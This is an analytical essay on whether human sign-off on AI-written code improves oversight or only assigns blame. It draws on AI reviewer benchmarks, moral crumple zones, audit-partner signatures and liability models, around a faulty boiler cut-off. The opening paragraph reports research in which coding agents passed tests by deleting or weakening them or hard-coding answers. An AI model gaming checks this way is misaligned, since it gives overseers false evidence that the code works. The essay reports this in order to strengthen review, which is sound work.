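An agent that can edit the tests can make them pass without fixing the program. It may delete a failing test, loosen the expected result, or write code that recognises the test's input and returns the right answer only for that input. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini gave agents tests that contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the tests. Leading models often did so. The tasks were deliberately impossible, so the results do not show how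 often agents cheat in ordinary work.

The approver can reduce both risks. Changes to tests appear in the pull request, and a deleted or weakened test deserves more attention than most new code. The company can also prevent the agent from editing certain tests, or have someone write them from the product's requirements before the agent begins. Passing those tests is then stronger evidence that the code is correct, because the agent's misunderstanding did not shape them.

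### What AI reviewers catch

A second AI can read 1,200 lines in minutes. Yang and colleagues tested how well AI reviewers find real bugs by having them review the pull requests that introduced the bugs. The reviewers did not know that a bug was present, and they were counted as finding it if one of their five most important comments identified it. The best reviewer found 71.9% of the bugs in open-source projects, compared with 47.7% for the best reviewer five months earlier.

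The original reviewers missed some of these bugs, which were discovered only after the merge. The best AI found 64.2% of these missed bugs, which is strong evidence that it can add to human review. It did worse on large changes and on bugs that required knowledge of other parts of the program. Performance also fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code. The AI reviewers mostly read and searched the code and seldom ran it.

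*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 265 changes that had introduced security flaws. The best single agent found 78.1% of the flaws, and all the agents together found 91.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0%, at an estimated 44 cents and 1.4 minutes per review. But the number of warnings did not reliably show whether a change was safe, because most agents raised nearly as many on versions with the flaw already fixed.

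The best systems in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) caught only about a third of known defects, a much lower figure than Yang's. The two tests used different bugs and scoring, and at least one system in *CR-Bench-v2* used an older model. The share of a reviewer's comments that are useful is a poor measure of how many defects it catches. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects.

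AI often helps grade these tests too. In *CR-Bench-v2*, one Claude model wrote the reference answers and another judged the reviews against them. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) discloses that AI models classified some of its results without any person checking, and that one of those models was also under test. Yang and colleagues used three models from different companies as judges and compared a sample of the models' verdicts with human ones, which makes their results more reliable.

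An AI reviewer can also miss the same faults as the code's author. In a very small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewed a function with a planted bug, the wrong method for estimating a rate between two known values. In all five runs, it questioned whether the data were in order but called the method correct. Across the tests, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much specialist knowledge the code required and which model reviewed it.

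Whether AI review makes people more careful seems to depend on how its output is shown to them. In a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024, reviewers took longer when they saw AI-written fixes, because they felt responsible for checking those as well. According to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), the delay disappeared when Meta showed the fixes only to the code's author and collapsed them for reviewers. In the 2024 experiment with planted faults, by contrast, the AI's comments narrowed people's attention. A simple precaution is to have reviewers write down their own findings before they see the AI's.

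*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Some of the rejected AI suggestions were surely bad, but an approver who routinely dismisses five out of six may also dismiss an important one.

### Whether other checks can replace reading

The evidence supports much of Seemann's argument that human readers miss bugs too, and that a process without human review only has to do better. An unaided reader in the 2024 experiment missed half of the planted faults, and the best AI reviewers now find well over half of the bugs in open-source tests. Nobody in these studies tested people and current AI reviewers on the same changes under the same conditions, so the percentages can't be compared directly. But for an ordinary change, a good AI review and independent tests probably catch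 more faults than a person who skims 6,500 lines an hour.

Human review still adds something, because AI reviewers and human maintainers tend to find different bugs. *PROBE* (2026) found that agents were better at finding logical errors that made a program subtly wrong, while people found more bugs that appear only in a particular environment or when someone looks at the output. A missing check for a dead sensor is a logical error, but a heating engineer may know from experience that sensors die, so the boiler company would want both kinds of reviewer.

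Testing alone is a weaker check than formal inspection. In the results McConnell collected, testing small pieces of a program typically found 15% to 50% of defects, fewer than inspection did. Agents can write far more tests than people can, but extra tests help only if some of them cover the conditions that matter.

Formal proof can show that a program meets a precise requirement for every possible input. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah used randomly generated programs to test compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. They reported more than 325 bugs. Even after six years of computing time, they found no wrong translations in the part of the CompCert compiler that its developers had proved correct.

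A proof is only as good as the requirement, however. Suppose the boiler company had proved that "whenever the reading is above 90 degrees, the burner is off". The faulty cut-off would satisfy that requirement, because a missing reading is not above 90. The company needed to require that the burner run only when there is a valid reading of 90 or below. Someone who understands boilers is more useful writing that requirement than scanning the code afterwards.

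For most changes, companies can reasonably rely less on line-by-line reading if the tests and AI reviewers are independent of the agent that wrote the code. This is harder to justify for a safety cut-off, where one missed fault can injure someone and even the best AI reviewer misses more than a quarter of known bugs. A company can spare six hours to read that code and ten minutes to test it with a dead sensor.

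## When a required signature improves oversight and when it only assigns blame

Reading the code for the boiler's new cut-off carefully would have taken about six hours, and the employee spent eleven minutes on it. Requiring a signature does not by itself ensure that a reviewer takes enough time. It can give the reviewer a reason to read the code carefully and the authority to reject it. It can also be liability theater, a requirement that assigns blame without making harm less likely.

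### Why companies want a named approver

If a whole team is responsible for checking a change, each member may assume that someone else has done it. Naming one approver gives that person a reason to check it carefully, because colleagues will ask them about any failure. The approver can also refuse a change because something about it seems wrong, whereas automated tests catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for. After an accident, investigators can see from the record whom to ask.

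These advantages depend on how the company runs its approvals. An approver who expects no consequences has little reason to examine the code, and one who holds up a release may suffer for it if managers reward speed, as Vlasceanu and Collins found in their interviews. The usual approval record also does not show what the approver read.

Companies could fix these problems with sign-off by giving engineers more time to review the code and protecting those who refuse to sign. But a company that mainly wants someone to blame has little reason to do so.

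### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) presents the best-known objection. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Managers had told workers to test valves in a way that cut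 corners, and had run the reactor for weeks with a pipe that kept clogging.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. Elish points out that, under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, the failure can only be the pilot's.

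In their contracts, the makers of coding agents do not promise working code, and they leave the customer to review it. If an agent omits a safety check, its maker has therefore broken no promise, and the person who approved the code looks like the one who failed.

The comparison has limits. The pilots of Flight 447 had less than five minutes, while a code reviewer faces no emergency and can take a week if the company allows it. Elish also writes about public blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. In the boiler case, the company would bear most of the tenant's claim, but one person can still be dismissed or criminally charged. In the Uber case, prosecutors charged only the safety driver, even though the car's built-in emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving.

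Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Because of a software error, it indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. The manufacturer took the blame. Elish suggests this was because investigators had already established the fault by the time the press took notice, and because the technicians had almost no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. An engineer who approves code loses the second protection, because the approval is proof that they had the chance to stop the fault, even if they could not realistically have seen it.

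### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies legitimise faulty algorithms. An agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human in charge, which lets both the agency and the company that sold the algorithm avoid responsibility.

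Some of the policies call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the person understands the algorithm and is free to overrule it. Green doubts that stronger wording is enough. He says in a University of Michigan news item (Hindi, 2025, *Green*) that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review. Even so, Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government.

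Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could go ahead.

His first point is weaker for code than for many government decisions, because an engineer can test code before approving it. For example, she can run the boiler's cut-off with the sensor disconnected and see that the burner stays on. An official who must act on a prediction that a defendant will miss a court date can't test it first. Experiments also show that people who take their time find a substantial share of the faults in code, though far from all.

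The point about legitimacy applies fully to the boiler company, which can truthfully tell customers that an employee approves every change. Some may buy the controller partly for that reason. A private company can't easily submit its software process to public review, but it could meet Green's demand for evidence. For example, it could plant known faults in practice changes and measure how many its reviewers find before relying on those reviewers for safety functions.

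### What an engineer gains by reviewing

The earlier Hand formula example can also show how the same review affects a company and its engineer differently. There, two more hours of review cost $300 and cut the chance of a $2 million harm by 0.1 percentage point, which is worth $2,000 to a company liable for the whole loss.

Now suppose the company punishes the approver in one harmful case in ten, and the punishment costs the engineer $20,000, perhaps in lost pay after a dismissal. For the engineer, the review saves

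0.001 × 0.1 × $20,000 = $2

The engineer has a thousandth of the company's incentive. If the company sets aside two paid hours for the review, $2 may be enough incentive, because the engineer gives up almost nothing to do it. The same $2 will not be enough for someone who has to do the review unpaid in the evening.

The table shows how the engineer's gain changes under other arrangements. The second row is based on an assumed 0.4% chance of harm without the review.

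| Arrangement | Engineer's expected gain from reviewing |
|---|---|
| $20,000 punishment in one harmful case in ten | $2 |
| The same, but only for approvers who skipped the review | $8 |
| $20,000 punishment in every harmful case | $20 |
| $3 million punishment in one harmful case in ten | $300 |
| $6,000 penalty for a skipped review, with a spot check on one approval in twenty | $300 |

Harsher punishment after an accident is a poor way to close the gap. Hardly any engineer could pay $3 million, and few would sign anything if they might have to. Spot checks can close the gap with a far smaller penalty because they look for skipped reviews, which may be common, instead of waiting for a rare injury. The company would need people to carry out the checks and a reliable way to tell a skipped review from a quick one.

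A company can also use rewards. According to research described by Nanyang Technological University (2026), audit firms gave short-term results less weight in a partner's annual share of profits and increasingly rewarded sustained performance.

The calculation leaves out much of what makes people careful. Most engineers would hate to have caused someone's burns, whatever the consequences for themselves, and most care what colleagues think of their work. The fear of losing a job can also influence them more than its expected cost would suggest. Deadlines make them less careful, because the trouble from a late release is certain and comes this week, while the accident is unlikely and may come after the engineer has changed jobs.

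The company's side of the calculation is also too simple. Under the insurance policy described earlier, the company would pay only $500,000 of a $2 million loss, so the review would save it $500 and the insurer the rest. The manager who sets the deadline pays none of the loss personally. Managers can therefore rush reviews even when the company has a strong financial reason to do them.

### When the user of an AI system should be liable

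*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) presents an economic model of whether liability should fall on the user or the maker of an AI system. In the paper's terms, the boiler company is the operator and the maker of the coding agent is the developer.

The operator chooses between a safe course, which earns nothing, and a risky one, which earns money but may injure a third party. The AI recommends one of them. If the AI is reliable on that occasion, its recommendation is correct; otherwise it is no better than a coin toss. The operator can pay to check the recommendation, which exposes some of the unreliable recommendations.

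If the operator is liable, it has the right incentive to check, because it bears the full cost of any harm. But the developer then has no incentive to make the AI more accurate, because customers in the model cannot observe accuracy and so will not pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the operator can take risks at the developer's expense.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making operators liable can be desirable only if it induces them to check the AI. If they would sign without checking, making them liable sacrifices the developer's investment for no benefit.

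Checking is worthwhile only for AI of middling reliability. The values in one of the paper's illustrations imply that a liable operator would not use an AI that is reliable less than about 14% of the time, would check one that is reliable between 14% and 89% of the time, and would trust a better one unchecked. In the same illustration, holding the developer liable becomes the better rule once the AI's reliability, before any extra investment, passes about 65%. The inputs are invented, so these thresholds do not apply to real coding agents, but the general result is that the case for holding the user liable weakens as the technology improves.

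When operators get better at finding mistakes, the developer may invest less in avoiding them, sometimes so much less that the overall result is worse.

Two of the model's assumptions matter for software companies. The first is that whoever is liable can pay, which a start-up may be unable to do. The second is that customers can't observe the AI's accuracy. If they could, operator liability would give both sides the right incentives. Published tests of coding agents partly reveal their accuracy, which is a reason to hold the agents' users liable for longer than the model suggests.

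The model also treats the operator as a single decision-maker. In the boiler case, the company is liable but an employee does the checking, so the company's liability improves checking only if managers respond by giving the employee time and authority.

### Auditors who sign in their own names

Auditing provides evidence on the effects of personal signatures. In many countries, the audit partner, who leads the team that checks a company's accounts, used to sign only the audit firm's name. Several countries then began to require the partner's own name, which let researchers compare audits before and after the change.

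The most favourable results come from the UK. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that audit quality improved after the UK began requiring the signature. Companies reported fewer abnormal accruals, which are entries for money not yet paid or received that look out of line with the business and can be a sign of manipulated profits. Auditors issued more qualified opinions, which state reservations about the accounts, and audit fees rose. Comparisons with similar companies in the US and elsewhere in Europe generally supported the finding that quality improved. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (Liu, 2017) found that financial analysts had better information about UK companies after the rule, partly because the audits had improved.

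The Netherlands introduced a similar rule with no such effect. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) compared Dutch audits before and after the rule, and also compared them with UK audits. They found no substantial change on several measures, and their statistical tests suggested they would have detected an effect large enough to matter.

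The US chose a weaker version. Since January 2017, audit firms have had to name the partner on a separate form, which they can file up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in an official filing. The partner still signs only the firm's name. Steven Harris, a member of the regulator's board, had wanted partners to sign the report itself but accepted the form as a compromise.

Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audits were better, faster and more expensive in the first year of the partner-naming rule. Because other things were changing at the same time, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, compared the affected companies with companies that had already been naming their partners and with companies whose auditors had signed just before the rule took effect. The rule made no statistically significant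 difference on eight of nine measures of quality. Fees rose about 4% more than in the group that already named partners, but no more than in the other group. CPA Practice Advisor (2019) reports that the researchers thought better technology and regulatory oversight might explain the general improvement.

Chan Li worked on both the UK study and this one, so rival camps of researchers don't fully explain the conflicting results. Unlike the US rule, the UK rule requires partners to sign the report itself. US partners also already faced more lawsuits and stricter inspections, so naming them may have added little. Cunningham and colleagues studied only the first months of the US rule.

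After a failure, a name can help people find other work by the same person. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) reports that when one of an audit partner's clients had to correct its accounts, shares in the partner's other clients performed 0.86 percentage points worse than those of other companies affected by the news. Similarly, after the boiler accident, a software company could recheck everything else the same employee had approved.

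Naming people can also backfire. In *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, Deng, Kim and Ye use a theoretical model to show that publishing partners' names lets rival employers see which partners are good. An audit firm may then assign its partners to less suitable clients to hold back their careers, which lowers audit quality. The US audit regulator also reports that the form used to name partners accounts for a large number of the deficiencies its inspectors find (PCAOB, 2025).

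An ordinary code approval is closer to the US form than to the UK signature, because the platform already stores the approver's name. Calling the approval a signature would add little. An audit partner leads the work, has years of training and can refuse to sign. If a personal signature has an uncertain effect on the partner, it is unlikely by itself to make an employee with eleven minutes to review the code much more careful.

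### Executives who certify accounts

After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executives and finance chiefs of US public companies to certify that they have read each financial report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the internal controls behind the figures. Someone who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or twenty if the offence is wilful.

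Studies of share prices have produced conflicting evidence on whether investors valued these certificates. Beverly Hirtle found in 2006 that shares in bank holding companies rose when their executives certified the accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya and two colleagues found in 2007 that the first round of certifications hardly moved prices. Neither result shows whether the accounts became more accurate.

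Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that companies manipulated their accounting entries less after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but more often changed real business decisions to reach profit targets, for instance by cutting research spending. The Act also brought in many other rules, and the preceding scandals had frightened companies, so the signature it required from executives may explain little of the drop in accounting manipulation. The shift to real decisions is still a warning, because a certificate about accounting does not cover whether spending cuts are wise. Similarly, an approver whose signature covers only the test results has less reason to think about what the tests leave out.

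Richard Scrushy, of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the certification rules. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud. Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. His case was the reverse of a moral crumple zone, since the person at the top signed and his subordinates were sentenced, some to prison. It also shows that a signature proves little when it covers only what the signer knew.

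Many executives now ask their subordinates to certify the parts of the accounts that those subordinates control. This gives more people a reason to check their own work, but it can also move blame down the hierarchy. The executives run the organisation that produces the figures, so they can hire more accountants or delay a report, while an ordinary code approver can't hire more reviewers or delay a release.

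### Six conditions for a meaningful signature

These cases suggest six conditions under which a signature is likely to reduce the risk of harm. They are inferences from different fields, and no experiment appears to have tested them together on a software team.

The signer needs to know the particular product well enough to recognise a dangerous omission. Someone who knows Python but not heating systems may read every line of the code for a cut-off without wondering what happens when a sensor fails. The signer also needs enough time, and the company has to count that time as part of the job, or deadline pressure will work against the two-dollar incentive.

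The approver needs evidence that could reveal a fault. The operators at Three Mile Island had plenty of information, but they could not see the reactor's water level. For software that controls equipment, the approver should have at least the requirements, the agent's stated assumptions, and the results of tests run with failed parts.

Engineers must be able to refuse to sign without damaging their careers. A written promise from the company helps, but a better test is whether anyone has refused recently and what happened to them. It also helps if a manager who overrules a refusal has to sign in the engineer's place, because the risk then falls on the person who chose to take it.

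A signature should also make a definite claim, such as "I have run this version with the temperature sensor disconnected, and the burner shut down." An engineer would have to do the test or lie to sign that, whereas "I approve this change" could mean almost anything. But people may ignore everything outside a narrow claim, as the executives' certificates show, so for a safety function someone has to decide first which dangers the claim must cover.

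Any punishment should depend on how carefully the signer reviewed the change. Staff will mainly learn to avoid approving risky changes if their employer dismisses whoever approved a faulty one, even after a careful review. But if the employer never punishes anyone, signers have only their conscience and reputation as reasons to be careful.

An approver who lacks competence, time, evidence or the power to refuse is held responsible for something they could not control. This makes them a moral crumple zone, even if they accepted the job willingly.

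### Other ways to organise approval

Few companies could afford to meet these conditions for every change. If only 100 of a company's 2,000 changes a year affect safety functions, limiting the two extra hours of review to those would cut the cost from $600,000 to $30,000.

Review graded by risk is most likely to fail at the grading step. An engineer in a hurry may call a change harmless, and even a small edit to a shared file can affect the burner. It is harder to avoid an automatic rule, such as one that requires the longer review for any change to the burner-control files or to code they depend on. Amazon's reported two-reviewer rule for listed systems has the same advantage.

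Independent verification adds a person who did not direct the agent and does not report to the manager waiting for the release. This person should choose their own tests, because if they only read the first reviewer's conclusions, each reviewer may rely on the other. Where the rule on responsible charge applies, the engineer who directed the work must still sign. Paying for both is expensive and makes sense mainly for code that can injure people.

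Another approach is to hold the company liable without naming an individual, which is broadly how EU product liability treats the tenant's claim. The organisation that sets deadlines and pays for tests then has the incentive to prevent harm, and no junior employee becomes the obvious scapegoat. But insurance weakens that incentive, bankruptcy can remove it, and a team without a named approver may have nobody who feels entitled to stop a release. The company can solve the last problem by giving someone the power to stop releases without making that person liable for those that go wrong.

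The law could also protect people who can document that they took care. But De Chiara and colleagues found that when operators can escape liability by checking the AI, they check too much, and sometimes only to shift the liability. For low-risk activities, the temptation to check for that reason grows as the check becomes less likely to find a problem.

In the boiler example, a $2 million harm has a 0.4% chance of occurring without the extra review, so the company's expected liability is $8,000. The review reduces the expected harm by $2,000. But if completing a review freed the company from all liability, even a worthless review that produced the same document would save it the full $8,000. The company would then have good reason to buy the cheapest review that a court would accept.

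Protecting only the employee would be safer. The tenant could still claim from the company, so the company would still want effective reviews, while a careful engineer would not have to fear punishment for an honest mistake. US aviation has a limited version of this. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional rule violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Software engineers might report a rushed approval before it hurts anyone if they could not be fired for it.

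For most software companies, the best combination seems to be company liability, automatic rules that send dangerous changes to a longer review, and protection for employees who review honestly. A personal signature is worth adding for dangerous changes if the company can meet the conditions for it to improve oversight, but on routine changes it mostly records who was available to sign.

### The boiler approval against the six conditions

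| Condition | What happened | What would have met it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The employee had no engineering licence, and their knowledge of burners is unknown | A reviewer who knows how heating controls fail |
| Time | Eleven minutes for 1,200 lines | About six hours, set aside in the release plan |
| Evidence | Passing tests, none of them with a missing reading | Results from a controller with its sensor disconnected |
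| Power to refuse | The employee could reject the change, but the consequences for them are unknown | A record of refusals that managers accepted |
| Defined claim | The employee accepted the change for use | A statement that the burner shuts down when a reading is missing |
| Sanction tied to care | The company can punish the employee after an accident | Spot checks on reviews, and no punishment for a careful reviewer who misses a fault |

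The approval fails the conditions on time, evidence and the claim, and the other three are uncertain or only partly met. Dismissing the employee would not correct any of these failures, because the next approver would see the same page with the same passing tests and might well approve the next fault just as quickly.

The employee would deserve much more of the blame if the company had made a proper review possible. Suppose it had chosen a burner specialist, set aside a full day and provided a test boiler, but the specialist had clicked "approve" after eleven minutes to leave early. The log would show the same name and review time in both cases.
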